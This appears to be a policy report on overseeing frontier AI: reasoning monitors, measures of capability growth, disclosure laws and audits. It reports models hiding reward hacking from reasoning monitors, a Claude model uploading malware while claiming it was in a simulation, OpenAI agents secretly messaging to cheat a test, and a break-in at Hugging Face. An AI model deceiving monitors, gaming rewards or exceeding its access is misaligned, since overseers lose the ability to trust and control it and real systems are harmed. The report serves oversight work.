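Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company built the monitors knowing what had happened. The filters on Fable 5, designed before Anthropic knew about the incidents, would have blocked the three main incidents. But Anthropic had switched such filters off to measure what the models could do. A developer that switches filters off needs another control, and a live monitor for actions outside the test can provide it without lowering the model's score.

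### When the model's reasoning is misleading

Many monitors, including OpenAI's for Astra, read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. This often reveals a plan before the model carries it out. The method fails if the model acts on reasons it doesn't write down, or writes down reasons that are wrong.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google caused the first of these problems by mistake. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

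Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used words related to cheating. Over the same period, signs of cheating in its answers became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

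Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. A monitor that caught only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, showing a 10% improvement while the problem got worse. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

The result fits an earlier OpenAI study, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which found that training against a model's written reasoning can quickly teach the model to hide its intent and continue misbehaving. Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that it, like Google, had accidentally trained on written reasoning, in a fraction of its training runs. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to prevent such accidents.

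Exempting the reasoning from penalties may not be enough. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised small experimental models only for their final answers. When the penalty was for admitting to a form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning as well. These were toy settings, so the effect may be weaker in real products, but developers routinely train models on their final answers.

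Reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any such penalty. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later gave the transcript to a new monitor that reads reasoning, the monitor accepted this explanation and missed the attack. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' training. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

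A developer should therefore compare a model's reasoning with evidence the model doesn't write, such as network traffic, file changes and password use. Unusual account activity triggered OpenAI's alert in July, and unusual data transfers triggered AISI's. Written reasoning was more useful afterwards, when investigators wanted to know why the agents had acted that way.

The developer also needs to know how much its monitors miss. It can estimate this by checking some answers for cheating without looking at the reasoning, then counting how many of the cheating answers the monitor flagged. If it trains the model to stop the behaviour that one monitor finds, it should keep another monitor entirely out of training. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it.

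## Measuring how fast capability changes from one model to the next

Four measures could quickly show developers and regulators roughly how much a new model improves on the last one. None of them shows whether a model can help someone make a virus or break into a bank, but a sudden jump in one of them is a good reason to run the slower tests that can.

| Measure | What it measures | Recent value | Who has the data |
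|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Under 10²⁶ for most Claude models released in 2026 | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Combined score on many benchmarks | 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone with access to the model |
| Time horizon | Length of task the model completes half the time | Up to 27 hours for public models | Testers with access to the model and timings of skilled people |
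| Pretraining loss | How badly the model predicts text after its first stage of training | 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, on different scales | The developer, unless it publishes the weights |

### Training compute

For a typical language model, the compute needed for pretraining is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ that state laws in California and New York use to define a frontier model. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and a cloud provider can roughly check it against the computing power the developer rented.

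Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

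Anthropic's policy gives an example in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A regulator could keep lowering a compute threshold to match, but the lower threshold would also cover more inefficiently trained models that pose little danger.

Capability also depends on compute used after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws assumed capability gains would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer.

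The disclosure also worries people who want countries to police AI agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. backslashN fears that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. But a reply to that post notes that the figure applies to "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable, the strongest, may have used more. Compute is probably still useful for finding the developers most likely to build a frontier model, but it is a poor guide to how much one model improves on the last.

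### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI measures ability more directly. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty. The method looks for the values that best fit all the known results, using a formula like this one:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))*

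Here *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *s* were 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty would score about 73%, and one 30 points above would score about 95%. The method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, so testers can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate.

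Outsiders can calculate an ECI score for any model they can use, which makes it the easiest of the four measures to check. The margin of error is still sizeable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score on the index has recently risen by about 16.6 points a year, so that interval spans about five months of progress.

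Scores from different versions of the index aren't interchangeable. Anthropic's own version uses a different selection of benchmarks and gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4, not 174. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic published in December, adds that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but tested OpenAI's models in their public setup. This makes the comparison between the two companies unreliable, though it matters less for comparing one Claude model with the next.

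### Time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, testers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and then have the model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR's time horizon, a task length in hours, is easier to understand than an index score. But it is also easy to misread, because real work may be messier than tasks with checkable answers. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the horizon could grow quickly from one model to the next with little improvement in biology.

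Anterola and colleagues rejected the time horizon as the basis for a regulatory trigger because, in May 2026, METR had only a few tasks that the best models couldn't complete. METR has since added harder tasks, so it can measure stronger models.

The time horizon and the ECI both show that progress sped up in 2024, but by different amounts. According to Epoch AI, growth in the ECI sped up by 90% that April, while growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October. A regulator who relied on either measure alone could easily misjudge the size of the change.

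### A trigger based on the rate of progress

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed using the ECI to detect whether AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. They calculate how fast a company's models are improving:

*rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between the two models*

The trigger fires if this rate is at least five times a baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. If a company releases frontier models more often than every three months, the calculation compares the new model with the latest frontier model that is at least three months older. Here, a frontier model is one that scores higher than all the company's previous models.

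The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the regulator kept updating the baseline, steady acceleration would raise it, and the trigger might never fire however fast progress became.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold for automated research. Anthropic's doubling has to last a year, which makes it closer to the factor of five than it looks. A company that doubles its rate for a year makes two years of progress, and one that goes five times as fast for three months makes 15 months of progress. Both gain a year over the usual rate. Gaining that year in a quarter of the time is harder, so Anterola and colleagues treat the factor of five as a minimum that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all implicitly accepted.

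They tried the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161. Opus 4.6, which scored 152, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was 134 days older than Mythos Preview. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below five.

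The last two rows of the next table apply the same formula and baseline to the later scores that 机器之心 reports.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (too close together to count) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 9.5 | 153 | 22.7 | About 1.4 |
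| Anthropic's unreleased models, August to November 2026 | 10.5 | About 92 | About 42 | About 2.5 |

The later ratios are rougher. Anthropic's index seems to have changed slightly, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140.5 in the December figures and 138 in the July calculation. The ratios also depend on which dates are used. The row for Fable 5.2 uses its public release on 9 November, but 机器之心 places the model in September, which would raise the ratio to about 2.2. Only the months are known for the unreleased models, so their ratio could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.8.

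Anthropic's unreleased models seem to have improved faster than its public ones. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available inside the company, because a company could otherwise avoid the trigger by delaying release. A gain of 21 points in three months would give a ratio of just over five, but holding the model back for another three months would lower the ratio to about 2.6. Counting from the internal date would require the company to report models that the public doesn't know about.

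### Would a different baseline have changed the answer?

The Mythos calculation depends heavily on the baseline, which covers roughly the year after progress sped up. If progress before April 2024 was slower by the factor Epoch AI found, a baseline from that period would be about 8.6 points a year instead of 16.4. The ratio for Mythos Preview would then be about 5.1, and the trigger would have fired.

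That estimate combines an industry-wide trend with one company's scores, so it is only a rough guide. But the proposal allows for a baseline from 2018 to 2024, and most of that period came before the acceleration. A regulator would have to choose the baseline period before looking at any particular model, because otherwise it could easily pick the one that gives the result it wants.

Errors in the scores matter less. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a published chart. If each were off by one point, the ratio for Mythos Preview would still be between about 2.1 and 3.4.

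Over short periods, though, the uncertainty in the index itself is large relative to the change being measured. Suppose two models each have a margin of error like Gemini 3 Pro's, about 3.4 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores has a margin of about 4.8 points. Over three months, that equals 19 points a year, or 1.2 times the baseline rate. A company progressing at the baseline rate could therefore appear to have stopped, or to be progressing more than twice as fast. The real margin is probably smaller, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some errors.

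A factor of five is high enough that noise is unlikely to set off the trigger, but so high that only an extraordinary jump would. A company would have to gain at least 20 points in three months. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, released about 11 months apart, differ by 22 points. The formula also measures only past progress. The researchers who built Mythos Preview didn't have its help for most of that work, so any acceleration it causes will appear only in later models.

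A lower trigger would give more warning. For example, a regulator could ask for extra tests when a company's rate reaches twice the baseline over six months. Measuring over six months instead of three would halve the margin of error. The trigger would still produce some false alarms, so it should lead to quick tests and an explanation from the company, but nothing as costly as a pause.

The formula also can't show why progress sped up. A company might just have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the company's models are improving unusually fast at AI research and whether its use of compute has jumped. They also argue that faster progress deserves attention whatever its cause, because society has less time to prepare for each new ability. That is a good reason to use the trigger for general caution, but a regulator who wanted to restrict automated research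 in particular would need evidence that automation caused the speedup.

The same rule could count doublings of time horizons instead of points. METR's original rate was one doubling every seven months. Five times that baseline would be a doubling about every six weeks, and horizons would grow more than fourfold in three months. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 80% in the same period. The latest rate is about 1.9 times the baseline, which is also well short of five.

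### The case for pretraining loss

The ECI and time horizons require a finished model, but pretraining loss is available earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers then give it text it hasn't seen and measure the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity. If the loss is 2 bits per token, the perplexity is 2², or 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

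On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of an unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or compress, an enormous amount of data. If that is right, a measure of prediction should track progress better than a collection of separate tests.

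According to 机器之心, Pachocki also gives more practical reasons for using loss. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It could provide warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for yet. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who help lead OpenAI, proposed a broader version, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, to raise those limits over time, and to show adequate safeguards before passing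 each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure.

Nobody knows where to set a limit on loss. OpenAI's November model has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither number shows what the models can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator could set the limit slightly below the loss of today's best model, which would at least require developers to pause and check before going further. But the regulator wouldn't know whether the dangerous level was just beyond the limit or far from it.

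Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI measured its losses on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and Anthropic's losses are on a different scale. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't comparable unless researchers correct for the difference. A shared limit would require all companies to use the same secret text and the same correction, and probably an outside body to test models that developers now keep to themselves.

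### Similar loss, different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and, in return for OpenAI's disclosure, publishes Anthropic's losses since 2023. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it does not measure any of the gains a model makes from reinforcement learning.

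The figures 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article show this clearly. Losses in the next table can be compared only within one company, but all the scores come from Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
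| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. That rate, about 24 points a year, is faster than the baseline in the Mythos calculation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites the same pair and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

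The problem is worse over longer periods. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's published losses show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. A change in how the models divide text into tokens could explain some of the similarity. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text.

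Loss can also exaggerate a change. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's losses had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the ECI had not sped up to match. A trigger set at five times the usual rate might already have fired if it used loss, but probably not if it used the ECI.

Loss is still useful despite these mismatches. Large improvements in pretraining seem to show up in it before reinforcement learning turns them into new abilities, so a sharp fall in loss is a good reason to prepare harder tests. But loss is a bad way to decide which finished model is more dangerous.

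### Ways around a limit

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their losses look worse with almost no downside, since the final product need not get worse and customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. A developer might change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of training, train the model on an extra objective besides prediction, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format.

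A developer could keep the measured loss high without cheating. Once a limit existed, the developer's engineers would have a reason to choose methods that did this, and they might have other good reasons for the same choices. An ECI score is harder to lower by accident or without a downside, because the developer would have to sell a worse product, or hide what the model can do and risk an auditor finding out.

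Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller model much harder at that later stage. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment's reward has a loophole, heavier training gives the model more practice at exploiting it.

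To support the idea that stronger pretraining may be safer, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated tests, the score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because there are only four models, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

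*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning would miss more of what the models do. OpenAI found the same pattern in its own models and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan acknowledges this problem but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too.

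That reply is only partly convincing, since a stronger monitor still can't read reasoning that the model never writes down, and would have to judge the model by its actions. Neither company has shown which stage of training adds more danger for a given gain in ability. Until someone does, limiting only one stage is risky, and developers should publish, alongside their losses, how much their models can do without written reasoning, as draganover recommends.

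### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much models would keep improving under a limit that developers obeyed. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each underlying model's perplexity on text from after its training, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date.

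The formula predicts that a model will score 6.9 points higher than one with the same perplexity released a year earlier. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as progress among the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would roughly halve the speed of progress. A gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the confidence interval). Ivanov points out that this might be the right amount of slowing. It would give testers and defenders more time but fall far short of a pause.

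The estimate may not apply to the leading companies. It comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably move money and researchers to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so progress at fixed perplexity could speed up. OpenAI's gain of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 shows how fast such progress can be when a company finds a productive new method. Open-weight developers may also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, a source of progress that the leaders don't have. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on the available computer. He also didn't study whether developers could inflate their perplexity.

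Ord worried that OpenAI's use of code would distort its results, because recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov got much the same result from code, web text and a mixture of other material, so the choice of text may matter less than Ord feared.

### Using several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a measure of the finished model's ability, such as the ECI. Kaplan would also track how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures could reveal changes that any one of them would miss.

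| What happens | Training compute | Pretraining loss | ECI and time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pretrains a much larger model | Rises | Falls | Rise only after later training |
| The developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain | Little change | Falls | Rise only after later training |
| Reinforcement learning improves an existing model | Rises somewhat | No change | Rise |
| The developer makes its loss look worse to stay under a limit | Little change | Stays high | Rise |

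The last two rows look similar, so a regulator who saw scores rising while loss stayed flat would have to ask the developer what had changed. The developer could find the answer in its training records. A regulator who had only the loss would see no change and have no reason to ask.

All four measures describe models that already exist. Knowing how a company does its research helps in anticipating the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and how the company divides its compute. If AI's share of the research rose sharply while ECI scores followed their usual trend, a regulator might have a few months' warning of faster progress. These figures come from inside the company and depend on how it defines "research", so Anthropic plans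 to let independent evaluators verify them. Lorica also thinks AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

More measures also mean more false alarms. Suppose a regulator watches four measures, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about any given model. If the errors are independent, about 19% of models will trigger at least one false alarm, but only about 1.4% will trigger two or more. A proportionate rule could therefore require quick tests when one measure jumps, and delay a release only if a second measure or the tests themselves confirm the change. The rule shouldn't require the second measure to be loss, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more dangerous without changing its loss.

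## Disclosure duties and independent checks

Developers hold most of the figures that could reveal a sudden jump in a model's ability. A disclosure law makes them share some of this information with a regulator or the public. Such a law is a regulator's least restrictive option, because each company still designs its own tests and safeguards. Officials who prescribed a particular filter would have to keep up with engineers' changes. Anthropic, for example, rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after releasing the model.

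Disclosure also produces evidence for later rules. If every large developer publishes its thresholds and test results, a legislature can compare them, and check which ones would have caught a real incident, before it makes any of them compulsory.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader and stricter bill on frontier models than the disclosure law the state later adopted, SB 53. He also convened the experts whose report led to SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach".

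### The laws in December 2026

Two of the four main laws are in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and that the amended version closely follows California's law. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

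The state entries in the next table come from the texts of the laws: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the AI Act with its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
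|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Yearly revenue that brings the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
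| Outside checks | Company describes its use of them | Company describes its use of them | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators for many models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

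When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve this purpose. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public has no right to see these summaries.

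The European code relies more on confidential reporting than California's rules do. A developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publishes summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk. European officials therefore get more detail than the public, whereas anyone can read a Californian framework.

### How the laws spare smaller developers

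A company that trains only models below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the state laws. A company that trains a larger model but earns less than $500 million a year has only light duties. It must report critical incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses.

This is roughly proportionate to the cost. If the full set of reports takes five people a year at $250,000 each, the total of $1.25 million would be 0.25% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 25% for one earning $5 million.

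The revenue test also creates a gap, because the civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no such penalty. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law published by the policy group ARI in August 2026, would replace revenue with spending. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better test here, because a company's sales don't determine how dangerous its model is.

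The compute test leaves out some models from large companies as well as those from small ones. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws would not have required release reports for those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards. The European threshold is ten times lower and would probably cover many of them.

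California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York's regulator can add some reporting requirements on its own, which makes the state's law easier to keep up to date but leaves companies less certain about what they will have to report.

### What counts as an incident

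The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

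The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore not have been reportable, since there were no known injuries and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The rule on deception might apply because OpenAI's agents secretly exchanged messages, but a lawyer could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and weren't deceiving OpenAI.

The European code is broader in this respect. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. That seems the better rule, because a regulator who learns of a theft only after someone is hurt can't warn people beforehand.

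The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This difference could matter a great deal when teams don't share information. At OpenAI, for example, staff saw warning signs in May that didn't reach the people running the tests in July. A company shouldn't get more time to report because of such a failure. In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

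The American fines are small for the companies they cover. For a developer earning $10 billion a year, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the American fine.

### Reporting by release and by calendar

A report tied to each release reaches readers when they need it, as people start using the model. But it focuses on one model and is easy to avoid, since a company doesn't have to publish a report for a model it never releases. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

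Anthropic's policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's public models, any internal model that does large-scale research entirely by itself, and any other internal model whose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The company must state whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

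Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Model 2, an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Model 2 had no system card that outsiders could consult.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the main changes in the 186-page document. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic released several models during those months, each with its own system card. A regular review of all safeguards is more likely to find a fault like this than reports on new models are.

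Reports published on a fixed schedule can be out of date when they appear. Anthropic may publish up to 30 days after the date its report covers, and the August report left out Claude Opus 5 because the model came out after the 15 July cutoff. If the next report comes six months later, readers could be relying on information seven months old by then. At METR's latest growth rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow almost fourfold in that time.

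Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It compares each model with those it has analysed, not just with the last one it built, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new analysis, although Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

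Combining the two schedules seems best, with a short report at each release and a full one every three months. This would take less work than a full report for every release and still cover internal models. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, and four full risk reports would have repeated a lot of material. The European code similarly requires a report before release and, in most cases, an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

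### Quarterly figures on automated research

ARI proposes more frequent reporting on the use of AI to do AI research. If this research speeds up, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than regulators can revise their standards. Each developer would file figures every quarter and report any material change in its use of automated research within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrows this schedule from American securities law for public companies.

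Companies would mainly report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each type of research. Their own estimates, such as how many researchers their AI replaces, would only supplement these figures.

Developers would also report how much of the AI's work people check. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 changes to its code each week and staff review 500 of them. If the agents start making 10,000 changes a week and staff can still review only 500, the review rate drops from 50% to 5%. A regulator could see this decline well before it caused an accident.

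ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which would also need to define a material change. A rise in the autonomous share of computing from 20% to 22% hardly warrants an urgent filing, but a rise to 45% does. Without a numerical threshold, cautious companies would report every change, while others would report almost none.

Most filings would be confidential, and only the figures on safety, evaluation and oversight would have public summaries. ARI would not allow companies to be penalized just for a truthful disclosure. This gives them less reason to hide bad news, but a regulator could still punish knowingly false filings.

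### Checking what companies report

Disclosure shows only what a company says about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety claims using information the public can't see. Several contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, but financial audits work in much the same way.

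Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At level 3, they assume even less, and at level 4, they can rule out the possibility that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

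Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today can't rule out serious deception by the company.

Besides querying the finished model, auditors need to examine its internals, its training process, and records of how the company uses its computing power, and to interview staff. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Their access has to cover unreleased models, because the danger can start with internal use.

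Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can also become outdated and misleading within days or weeks. They say auditors should state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Under their proposal, auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, and review a company again after a major release or serious incident.

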